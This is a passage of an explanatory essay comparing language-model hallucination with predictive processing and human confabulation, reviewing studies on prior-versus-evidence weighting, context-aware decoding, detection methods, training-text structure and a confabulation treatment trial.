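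The mapping works much less well for a question asked with no source text. When Kalai asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, the context contained his question but almost no evidence about the answer. When signal precision is close to zero, the formula returns the prior mean, however precise the prior is. The chatbots can't have weighted the evidence wrongly, because they had none to weight.

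The formula also implies that a good observer would be unsure in this situation. Precisions add, so an uncertain prior with no evidence leaves an uncertain estimate. Misplaced precision doesn't explain why a chatbot presents one draw from such a wide distribution as a fact. Rewards for guessing at least explain why the chatbot answers at all, and Buck and colleagues allow for a similar influence in people. In their model, a person may decide that she heard her name partly because she would like it to be true, without any change in what she perceived.

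A language model has no separate channels for priors and evidence, because the same weights store facts and interpret the context. Researchers can separate their effects only by experiment, for example by comparing a model's answers with and without a document in the context.

### Models that follow the prior against the evidence

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 tasks whose answers follow entirely from the prompt. In one, the model had to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". When it had to count repeated letters, it did well when the count was a multiple of ten and got almost all other counts wrong.

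The researchers tried two remedies. They instructed the model not to rely on prior knowledge, and separately they retrained a single layer on examples of the task. None of the test answers appeared in those examples, so the model could not have memorised them during retraining.

| Task | Original accuracy | With the instruction | With one layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
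| Shifting letters | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The instruction gave no information about the answers, so its success suggests that the model was often already able to solve the counting and acronym problems. The retraining results are harder to interpret because thousands of examples may also have taught the model the task. However, retraining helped less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is common enough to bias the model toward it.

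The strong-prior theory would lead us to expect these errors, but we could also expect them without a theory of the brain. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues had already argued from the training objective that models would do worse when the correct answer was an improbable string of text, since any system that learns to predict text should lean towards common text.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, come closer to measuring a precision. They found that the last stage of a language model contains a single direction, in the geometric sense, that encodes how common each token is. This let them split the model's prediction into two parts:

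P(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ acts much like precision, since raising a Gaussian prior to the power λ multiplies its precision by λ. Word frequency has no influence at λ = 0 and full influence at λ = 1. In Llama models, λ fell as a coherent passage went on and jumped back up when the researchers spliced in text from the middle of a different article. It stayed high when they shuffled the words. Plain Bayesian updating would keep λ at 1 as evidence accumulated, so these models do something more adaptive than applying a fixed prior.

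Liu and colleagues also reduced λ to 65% of its normal value in a small Llama model that was solving 1,536 school mathematics problems. Errors fell by 14.3%, from about 189 to 162. In one problem, the unmodified model did not count the host of a party because a comma was slightly more probable than the word "invited". Raising λ made the model perform worse, as did changes of the same size in random directions.

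However, the improvement was statistically significant in only two of the nine models tested. Zhang and colleagues had earlier removed a similar word-frequency direction from Llama 3 and found no significant benefit on their counting and acronym tasks. A bias toward commas is also very different from a belief about who wrote which dissertation. Liu and colleagues propose λ as a possible warning sign of hallucination but have not tested it as one.

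### When the model knows the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how larger commercial models handle conflicts between priors and evidence. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. With only the two names to choose from, the models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

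Separate questions tested the models on the deciding facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got both relevant facts right for 76% of the main questions but still chose the wrong answer in 19% of those cases. With more reasoning, that error rate fell to 2.6%. Many of the errors were therefore failures to use information the model had.

It is less clear that a strong prior caused these errors. Hu and colleagues offer a theorem in which the model favors the association that is more frequent in its training text, but the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. It describes what happens if a model ignores the evidence, not why it would do so. The results contradict the most obvious version of the prior, a preference for famous names, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers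 suggest that more specific associations, such as those between a person and a prize or university, caused the errors, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

In another set of 500 questions, the prompt contained the deciding information. In the motivating example, a person who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On everyday puzzles of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

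### Altered pictures and silent recordings

Images offer a closer parallel to perception than text does, because the evidence arrives as sensory data. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. Leading models of the time counted correctly in the originals but averaged only about 17% accuracy on the altered versions, usually giving the normal number. Telling them to rely only on the image raised accuracy by just two percentage points or so, although a similar instruction had helped Llama 3 count letters. The models may never have extracted the extra stripe from the picture, in which case they lacked the evidence rather than giving it too little weight.

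Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, resembles the conditioned-hallucination experiment most closely. It converts a recording into an internal representation and then writes the transcript token by token, as a language model does. In silent stretches it sometimes writes sentences nobody spoke, such as "thanks for watching". *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts examined, more often for speakers who paused longer.

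Like the participants who reported absent tones, Whisper produces the expected output when the signal is missing. But silence is good evidence that nobody is speaking, and a program trained on enough correctly labelled silence should learn to write nothing. Whisper was trained on recordings and transcripts from the internet, where subtitles probably often thank the viewer over a silent closing screen. Such subtitles would explain both when the error occurs and how it is worded. The strong-prior theory explains the timing, but it explains the wording only when combined with the training data.

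### Turning up the evidence

If a model gives its context too little weight, software can compensate. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed a method called context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). The model computes the probability of each possible next token *y* twice, once with the document *c* and the question *x*, and once with the question alone. The software then combines the results:

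adjusted probability of *y* ∝ P(*y* | *c, x*) × [P(*y* | *c, x*) ÷ P(*y* | *x*)]^α

The ratio in brackets shows how much the document raised or lowered the token's probability, and α sets how much to amplify that effect. Suppose a document says that a committee meets on Thursday, but committees in the training text usually met on Tuesday. Without the document, the model gives Tuesday 90% and Thursday 10%. With it, Tuesday still leads by 55% to 45%. At α = 1, Tuesday's score is 0.55 × 0.55 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.34, and Thursday's is 0.45 × 0.45 ÷ 0.1, or about 2.03. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives Thursday a probability of about 86%.

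The method can be interpreted as increasing the precision of the evidence. If the model's answer with the document is the product of a prior and the evidence, the formula leaves the prior unchanged and raises the evidence to the power 1 + α. For Gaussian quantities, this multiplies the precision of the signal by 1 + α. With α = 1, the listener who put the sound at 2 degrees would move the estimate to 3.3 degrees.

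Context-aware decoding can't help when there is no document, because the two sets of probabilities are then identical and the ratio is always 1. It can also amplify a document's mistakes, or exaggerate small differences when the document and training already agree. AdaCAD, a 2024 successor by Han Wang and colleagues, addresses the last problem by setting α for each token according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

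In 2025, Minder and colleagues identified a direction inside a model that controls whether the model follows its context or its training when the two conflict. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted this direction in Llama 3, accuracy fell to about 10% on counting and 4% on acronyms. The direction works for conflicts between facts, but it evidently doesn't control every kind of prior.

Engineers arrived at these methods without needing predictive processing. Liu and colleagues trace the idea of subtracting a model's default expectations to 2016 work on dialogue systems that aimed to stop programs from giving the same bland replies to everything.

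### A detector built on predictive coding

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, does start from neuroscience. Predictive coding is a specific version of predictive processing, in which the brain passes prediction errors from one level to the next. Bhatt's main signal, Uptake, measures how much a document changes the probability of the answer:

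Uptake = D[P(answer | question, document) ‖ P(answer | question)]

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A low value should mean that the model would have given the same answer without reading the document, which Bhatt treats as a sign of hallucination. The detector combines Uptake with other signals, including whether a claim survives paraphrasing and whether the paraphrase contradicts the answer.

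On 200 answers, half of them hallucinated, the unsupervised version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.80. Given a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one, it ranks them correctly 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.86. Supervised versions with extra signals reached 0.87.

These scores don't show that the neuroscience helped. Bhatt gives no result for Uptake alone and ran no rival detector on the same 200 items. Bhatt compares the new detector with Lynx, a much larger one, but uses AUROC on 200 items for the new detector and accuracy on 15,000 for Lynx, so both the measures and the samples differ. In the discussion, Bhatt claims that the unsupervised version beat all but one of the supervised models, but it ranks last in the paper's table.

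The theory doesn't establish whether correct answers should have high or low Uptake. According to one passage, correct answers will diverge strongly from what the model would have written without the document, but according to another, they need minimal divergence because the model's memory and the document agree. Either can happen. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, a correct answer will have almost no Uptake, because the model would have said Paris anyway.

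Bhatt approximates Uptake by taking the log-probability of the answer with the document and subtracting its log-probability without the document. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio used in context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues had published three years earlier without invoking predictive coding.

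## How brains and models are corrected by the world

Context-aware decoding and Bhatt's detector both need a document to compare with the model's answer. A brain has new evidence from the senses to compare with its predictions at almost every waking moment. A language model receives an error signal during training, and it can check some statements if developers connect it to a search engine, although neither works quite the way the senses do. The most common objection to comparing language models with brains, that models have no error signal and no way to test their statements against reality, is therefore overstated.

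### The predictive loop, step by step

Active inference, a branch of predictive processing, covers action as well as perception. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop. Suppose a woman picks up a milk carton she believes is full.

1. Her brain predicts how heavy the carton will feel and sets the force of the lift to match.
2. The carton is nearly empty, so her hand shoots up. The difference between the expected and the felt weight is the prediction error.
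3. The error travels to higher levels of the brain's model, which revises its estimate of how much milk is left. The precision assigned to the error determines how large the revision is.
4. She shakes the carton or looks inside. This gives her new evidence on exactly the point in doubt, and the loop starts again.

An action can also remove an error by changing the world instead of the belief. Someone whose temperature drops below the 37°C the body expects can shiver or ask for a blanket.

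Acting also affects what people learn. Di Paolo and colleagues describe an experiment with three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. After using Velcro mittens to handle toys, the infants recognized the same actions when an experimenter wore similar mittens.

Prediction error measures a mismatch with sensory signals, which can mislead, so the loop doesn't give the brain direct access to facts. Sensory signals are still useful because the scene in front of a person causes them and she can get more of them by moving, neither of which is true of a language model's error signal.

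### Training measures distance from text

In pretraining, the optimisation program computes a penalty for each prediction, called the loss:

loss = −ln P(next token in the text)

Suppose a training document contains "completed in 2001", and the model gives 2001 a probability of 10% and 2002 a probability of 30%. The loss is 2.3. If training raised the probability of 2001 to 40%, the loss would fall to 0.9. To work out how to change the weights, the program starts from a simple difference for every token in the vocabulary:

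error = (1 if the token came next, otherwise 0) − P(token)

In this case, the error is +0.9 for 2001 and −0.3 for 2002. The program then works backward through the model to find the weight changes that would raise the score of 2001 and lower the others. These values are prediction errors in the ordinary sense, and the program computes them for every token in the training text.

However, training favors 2001 only because the document contains it. If a web page mistakenly gave the year as 2002, the errors would be +0.7 for 2002 and −0.1 for 2001, and training would push the model toward the false date.

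Post-training can tie a model's corrections more closely to the facts. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code, and a human rater may notice a false claim. But raters can't look up everything, and accuracy scores reward lucky guesses.

When people use the finished model, its predictions are no longer compared with real text. In pretraining, the program adds the real next token to the context even when the model favoured another. A chatbot's answer has no real next token, so if the sampler draws 2002, that becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, and no prediction error is calculated.

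In the 2023 blog post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar note that predictive processing usually assumes a continuous loop, with no division between training and use. The theory does distinguish between fast and slow learning, which partly parallels how language models work. A user's correction alters the model's current estimate, much as a new sensation does in a brain, but the model's slow learning stops when training ends.

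### A reference with and without search

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a full reference to Kalai's dissertation, and the model's most probable year is 2002 instead of 2001.

| Stage | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The context contains only the question | The model writes a query, and software adds a library record dated 2001 to the context |
| Writing the year | The sampler picks 2002 | The record can make 2001 more probable than 2002 |
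| After the answer | The false year stays in the context | Software can look up the finished reference and add the result |
| First possible mismatch | When a person tries to find the dissertation | When the record enters the context |

Without search, the chatbot can produce the reference, format it and explain its importance while receiving no evidence against it. A reader may not discover the error until weeks later, in a library, and the model will get no information about it unless someone reports it in the same conversation.

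With search, the model receives the record that conflicts with its default answer before it writes a year, but it doesn't always give the record enough weight. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) tested an ordinary pretrained model with and without retrieved passages. The passages raised the share of correct answers from 17.0% to 28.5% on a set of questions that people had typed into Google, but lowered it from 49.3% to 48.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

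If a lookup after the answer doesn't find a reference, the reference may be invented or the index may be incomplete. A lookup can also wrongly confirm an invented reference, because the false citations that Yin counted are now in the reference lists of real papers. A search engine could return one of those papers as evidence that the cited work exists.

The contrast with human perception is weaker for bibliographic facts. Nobody can see or hear the year of someone else's dissertation, so a person who misremembers it also has to consult a document. A chatbot with a good search engine can correct such errors in much the same way as a scholar, but it has no comparable way to correct a mistake about whether a milk carton is full.

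### How one error leads to the next

Suppose the chatbot has named a false title about boosting, a machine-learning technique, and the user asks for a summary. In training text, a title about boosting usually precedes a description of boosting, so the model will give high probability to text describing a chapter on that subject. It may then add a main theorem and some later work that built on it. Each sentence is false, even though it is a good prediction given the previous ones.

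A simple calculation shows how much depends on catching errors early. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *e* of introducing an error, and any error spoils the result, the chance of a sound result is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each reasoning step has a 5% chance of error, 20 steps give a sound result only 36% of the time. If the model finds and repairs four out of five errors before building on them, the effective error rate drops to 1%, and the chance of a sound result rises to 82%. Real errors aren't independent, as the summary of the false dissertation shows, and some do no harm. Still, long reasoning can multiply errors or remove them, depending on how well the model finds its own mistakes.

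A model can find a mistake without outside help if something in its context or weights conflicts with the mistake. Spelling out "DEEPSEEK" helped DeepSeek-R1 count the Ds, and longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 use facts it already had about the scientists. But when a model guesses the title of an obscure dissertation, longer reasoning may produce nothing that contradicts the first guess.

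*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) uses active inference to predict when longer reasoning will do harm. Bogdan considers an agent that doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. Each new clue tells the agent something about the world but also commits it more firmly to an estimate of that reliability, and Bogdan's mathematical model penalizes this commitment. If the agent is uncertain enough about the reliability of its evidence, the best policy is to stop after a few strong clues. Language models should therefore do worse on unanswerable questions when a prompt tells them to reason at length.

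Bogdan registered this prediction before collecting the data. Seven models answered 31 questions whose correct response was that the answer could not be determined, such as forecasts about events with no precedent. They also answered 14 control questions about arithmetic and probability. The prompts asked for a direct answer, for about 3, 7 or 15 steps of reasoning, or for reasoning of any length. Each model answered every question five times with each type of prompt, which produced 7,875 answers.

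| Instruction | Correctly answered "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| No limit | 62.1% |

Average accuracy on the control questions changed by less than two percentage points. After allowing for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates that instructed reasoning lowered scores on the unanswerable questions by 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5.

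The result is less general than it appears from the pooled figure. The three Qwen models showed a clear decline. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to decline, but neither result was conclusive on its own, and the small model Phi-3.5 improved with reasoning. When the analysis allowed the instruction's effect to vary by question, the probability of a harmful effect was 93.5%, just below the 95% threshold Bogdan had set for the main test.

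Active inference predicted this in advance, and the prediction largely came true. But about 70% of the total decline came with the first request to reason, in three steps or fewer, so the length of the reasoning may matter less than the change from answering directly to arguing for an answer. A prompt to reason might simply reduce models' tendency to abstain. The control questions can't rule this out, because abstaining was never the right answer to them. The statistical account already implies that models will abstain less when a prompt pushes them to commit to an answer, as GPT-5-mini did.

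### Passive models and open loops

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that the missing loop affects much more than the correction of single errors. The group includes Andy Clark and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of active inference. On their view, a living organism constantly tests its best model of the world because it has to predict and control the sensory consequences of its own actions. Generative AI systems learn passively and lack this test, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

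The argument is about understanding, and we can't use it to predict how often a model will state falsehoods. Passivity would explain false dissertation titles only if a system that had tested its beliefs through action would recognize when it had no basis for an answer.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines passive training as training on data that someone else selected rather than data the learner gathered. Animals explore partly to reduce their own uncertainty, which requires some estimate of what they don't yet know. The paper recommends giving AI systems an explicit estimate of this kind, so that they can look for informative experiences and calibrate their confidence.

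Pezzulo and colleagues also point out that humans and AI systems learn in opposite orders. A child handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile", whereas developers often build robot controllers on top of models already trained on language. But they concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential. Passive training may never hit a fundamental limit, and active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

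Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, replied to the original argument before the journal issue containing it appeared. They hold that passivity is a matter of degree. A chatbot's output affects the world when people publish it, carry out its plans or pass on its explanations, and when other software uses it. Some of these effects end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

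Kulveit and colleagues think the important difference is that a model's feedback loop is open. The model's output changes the world, but the model hardly ever receives the results as input. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation only about once a year. The loop could close if model outputs entered the next training set, if developers fine-tuned models on user conversations, or if the weights changed continuously during use. Web search and a growing conversation already provide minimal feedback, but this feedback doesn't change the weights.

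In their reply, Kulveit and colleagues also offer an explanation of hallucination. They ask us to imagine a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to other speakers, years and places. If someone exclaims that heretics must die, the speaker might belong to a history of the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or a group of friends playing a video game, and the listener has to keep all three possibilities open to predict the next words. Fictional worlds would seem as real as current events to such a listener. Pretraining puts a model in a similar position, so we should expect some hallucination.

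One prediction is that presenting training documents in a more systematic, stable context should reduce hallucination. Another is that letting a model observe the results of its actions should increase its self-awareness.

### Does stable training text reduce hallucination?

Shi and colleagues came close to directly testing the first prediction, in a study published a month before the prediction was. Developers usually fill each training sequence with unrelated documents. Shi and colleagues linked each of 235 million documents to those most similar in topic, then followed the links to put related documents next to one another. They trained otherwise identical models on the reordered text and on the shuffled text.

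Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, removed a different source of instability. The standard method joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, which splits many documents. A program may then define a variable in one sequence and use it in the next, where the definition is missing. A model trained on such fragments learns to write names that nothing in the context supports. Ding and colleagues instead packed whole documents into the sequences, cutting only those too long to fit.

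In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues began each document with the address of its source website for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the rest so that the finished model would also work without them.

| Study | Change to the training text | Result when the context contains the evidence | Result when the model must answer from its weights |
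|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Related documents together | Faithfulness to the context up by 16% | TriviaQA: 49.3% before, 48.0% after |
| Ding and colleagues | Documents kept whole | Correct answers when a passage contradicts memory: 45.6% before, 51.0% after | TriviaQA: 57.0% before, 57.2% after |
| Gao and colleagues | Source labels | Not tested | TruthfulQA: 35.2% before, 38.5% after |

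Ding and colleagues also counted undefined names in code, a kind of hallucination that a program can detect exactly. On one set of programming tasks, the share of outputs with at least one undefined name fell from 9.5% to 4.0%.

Stable context therefore reduces errors in which the model departs from the text it is given. But reordering documents or keeping them whole made almost no difference to how well the model answered trivia questions without a passage. The overheard-conversation picture should apply most strongly to these questions, since a listener who can't tell fiction from news should also misremember the news.

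The source labels raised scores by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. But Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and tested it on 1,000 questions or fewer, so part of that difference could be chance. Training an unlabelled model on 50% more text raised the score almost as much, to 37.8%. Other results fit the prediction better. Putting the address of a trivia site before each question raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. Scrambled addresses also worked as labels, which suggests the benefit comes from grouping documents by origin.

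Adding more labels to training text doesn't always help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that website addresses speed up training but that quality scores and topic labels don't. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with a controlled structure and found that labels can harm performance on some tasks. A model that always receives the label gets less practice at working out the hidden source from a short passage, and most users provide short passages without labels.

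None of this requires active inference. Ding and colleagues derived their prediction from the training objective, reasoning that if the evidence for a word is missing from the sequence, the model has to learn to produce the word without it. This also explains why the benefit appears mainly when the context contains evidence. A test that favoured Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that labels reduce invented facts, such as birthdays, by more than we would expect from the improvement in general ability.

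### Acting and self-awareness

To explain the second prediction, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. She could look for her hair colour on the screens, but it would be quicker to wave a hand and see which figure waves. Similarly, a model that observes the effects of its own output should learn which parts of the world depend on it. In the earlier blog post, Kulveit and Hadshar called this idea "speculative".

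Software agents now complete a fast version of the loop. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the program. The message is a mismatch that the agent's own action caused, so it is much closer to step 4 of the milk-carton example than anything in pretraining. But if the weights stay fixed, the agent won't remember the episode in its next task unless software stores a record of it.

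Better self-description in newer models would not by itself confirm the prediction. The web now contains much text about language models, and a model can learn facts about itself from that text without acting, just as the person at the cameras could learn her own hair colour from a description. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same interactions, with one copy learning from its own interactions and the other from recordings of a different model's, and then compare how well each predicts its own behaviour. If only the content of the interactions mattered, the two copies should do equally well.

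Self-awareness in this sense also differs from knowing what one doesn't know. An agent could reliably recognize the effects of its own commands and still invent a dissertation title when it has no search tool.

### Reality testing as a remedy

If the missing comparison causes hallucination, developers can try to supply it. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) look to psychiatry for ways to do so. In cognitive behavioural therapy, people who hear voices learn to question the experience by asking whether it makes sense and whether others perceive it too. De Boer and colleagues compare this practice, called reality testing, to four AI techniques.

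| Clinical practice | Counterpart in software | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the experience makes sense | Reasoning step by step and re-examining the answer | The same model |
| Judging how plausible it is | Measuring semantic entropy | Several answers from the same model |
| Checking it against external reality | Retrieving documents and citing them | Texts outside the model |
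| Asking whether others perceive it | Having several models criticize an answer | Other models |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If three attempts produce three different dissertation titles, the result is about 1.1, and if all three titles match, it is 0. The method would probably catch the invented birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it would miss a popular misconception that the model repeats every time.

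Cross-checking between models has a similar weakness. It would have exposed the three chatbots' conflicting dissertation titles, but models that learned from the same web pages can share the same mistake. A patient who hears a voice gets a better check by asking a friend, because the friend can listen for it independently. Of the four techniques, only retrieval brings in evidence that no model generated, provided the documents are reliable.

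All four techniques are older than the paper. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2020 that already used retrieved documents in training, and present retrieval simply as a way to answer questions that need factual knowledge. In April 2024, Ding and colleagues listed retrieval, better prompts and context-aware decoding among the existing remedies for hallucination. De Boer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper for semantic entropy and acknowledge in their conclusion that both fields "already use" strategies of this kind. The analogy organizes known remedies, but there is no sign that it led to their development.

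They also limit the likeness to observable behaviour and describe the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. They say that systems such as ChatGPT can't verify facts in real time, but this is true only of models without tools. Kulveit and colleagues were already discussing chatbots with live web search in 2023.

Extra computation often reduces a model's errors by allowing more checking. De Boer and colleagues also suggest that sleep, lower stress and a regular routine may help patients in a similar way, by restoring the resources needed to monitor errors. These measures are already standard care, so the proposal mainly changes the explanation for why they might help. Bogdan's results weaken the premise that extra computation reduces errors, since several models became worse at recognizing unanswerable questions when they reasoned for longer.

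A patient who has learned in therapy to question a voice can keep doing so after the therapy ends, but a chatbot that loses its search tool can go back to giving the false year.

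## How memory gaps are filled, and what stops a false answer

A chatbot without a search tool could avoid giving a false year by saying it doesn't know. Many people with severe amnesia do this when asked about a day they can't remember. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, point out that some amnesic patients never confabulate, so a gap in memory can't be the whole cause. Most theories of confabulation therefore propose a process that normally stops a false memory before a person states it or acts on it. If language models have a similar process and state falsehoods when it fails, calling those falsehoods "confabulation" helps explain them.

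### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in malnourished alcoholics more than a century ago. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe amnesia that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation. In one, a patient covers a gap in memory, often with a real memory from another time. In the other, dreamlike ideas come unprompted. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the modern terms, provoked and spontaneous confabulation, to this distinction.

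Clinicians can provoke confabulation with questions that almost nobody could answer. In the Dalla Barba interview, a standard set of 60 questions, the clinician asks what the patient did on 13 March 1985 and what the invented word "adikapo" means. The right response is "I don't know", but a confabulating patient may give an answer.

Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a question to prompt it. Schnider reserves the term "behaviourally spontaneous" for patients who act on their false ideas. For example, a retired psychiatrist kept leaving therapy to see patients, and a young lawyer with inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court. Such patients are amnesic and disoriented, but most of their false ideas can be traced to real experiences, usually habits.

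Today doctors see this condition most often after a head injury, encephalitis or a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, at the base of the brain. According to Schnider, the location of the damage matters more than its cause. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, every reported patient with a well-defined lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or to regions directly connected with it. The hippocampus, which stores new memories, is often intact in these patients but sometimes completely destroyed. Damage to the hippocampus affects how much they remember, but not whether they confuse past and present.

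Triviño's patients fit this anatomy less well. All 20 acted on false beliefs, but many had had right-hemisphere strokes, some well away from the orbitofrontal cortex.

### A filter for memories that don't belong to the present

Schnider explains spontaneous confabulation by the failure of a reality filter, which normally suppresses memories that have no bearing on the present. His evidence comes from a simple picture task:

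1. In the first run, a person sees a long series of pictures and says whether each one has already appeared. Any picture that looks familiar is a repeat, so familiarity is enough.
2. In the second run, the person sees the same set of pictures and has to report only repeats within this run. Now every picture looks familiar, including those appearing for the first time in the run.

Healthy people complete the second run easily and with very few errors, as do amnesic patients who don't confabulate, within the limits of their memory. Patients who confuse reality falsely report many more repeats as the runs go on, even though they get breaks of 30 to 60 minutes between runs and healthy people get one minute. The increase closely tracked how disoriented the patients were, and their sense of reality recovered when their performance did.

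The filter appears to work very early. In brain recordings from healthy people, first appearances in the second run produced a distinctive response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signals related to recognition came at 400 to 600. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognizes what the memory is.

He thinks the filter grew out of extinction, an animal's ability to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. The psychiatrist, for example, kept going to look for patients despite never finding any waiting. In another experiment, amnesic people had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but were slower to switch when the target stopped appearing. Dopamine, which helps the brain process reward, also affects the filter. Healthy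 people made more false reports on a difficult version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

This is strong evidence for a specific deficit, but the deficit concerns time. The psychiatrist had treated patients in the past and wrongly thought she still did. The filter does less to explain why a patient defines "adikapo", because the patient has no old memory of the word for the filter to suppress.

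### Retrieval without checking

Moscovitch, Gilboa and their colleagues in Toronto propose that monitoring can fail at two points. Early in retrieval, before a person is aware of a memory, one process judges whether the memory is relevant and produces a feeling that it is right. Later, the person can search memory deliberately and check the result against other knowledge. If the early process fails, a wrong memory may feel so right that the person sees no reason to check it. If the later process fails, the person may have doubts but can't use them to find a better answer.

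The patient HW noticed that a four-month marriage didn't fit with having a 32-year-old child, but he explained the conflict by adding an adoption to his story instead of withdrawing it.

In Hirstein's two-stage account, a damaged system produces a false claim and executive processes then fail to reject it. The account also covers claims about perception and the body. A patient with damage to only the first stage should have little to say about yesterday and admit it, as amnesics who don't confabulate do. The account also implies that treatment could reduce confabulation by improving these executive processes, without restoring the lost memories.

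Other theories attribute confabulation to motives. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists proposals that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment, to keep a coherent sense of self, or because they recall pleasant things more readily. Embarrassment might explain why someone invents an answer to a doctor's question, but not why someone would leave a therapy session to look for patients who aren't there.

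### Treating confabulation by showing patients their errors

Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment at a hospital in Granada between 2013 and 2015. They found only two earlier reports, each on a single patient. One patient needed 51 sessions and the other 76.

The new treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a short news story or a photograph from the patient's own life. The therapist asked the patient to recall the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and to say where each memory had come from. She then went through the answers, showing the original items again to leave no doubt about the mistakes. She told the patient to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

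Ten patients received the treatment immediately, and ten went on a waiting list. Both groups took the same memory test, without feedback, before and after the three weeks. The test items did not appear in the treatment sessions.

| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
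| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Five patients from the waiting list later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Before treatment, all ten patients in the first treated group acted on false beliefs in daily life, nine of them every day. Afterwards, only one still did so, occasionally.

The effect is large, but the trial was small and not randomized: the researchers assigned patients in order of arrival and later by where they lived. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients received no other therapy to match the attention the treated patients got. The evidence that the benefit lasted comes from five people, only two of whom were followed up after more than three months. The trial also excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, so the treatment remains untested in typical Korsakoff's syndrome.

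The patients' ability to learn and recall word lists did not improve significantly, which supports the prediction that confabulation can decrease while the underlying amnesia remains. Confabulations fell by about 22 and correct answers rose by about 21, so the patients did not improve by staying silent more often. The treated patients seem to have had many of the right answers available all along.

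A language model that learns to abstain behaves differently. Abstaining spared GPT-5-mini many errors, but it also cost the model a few correct answers.

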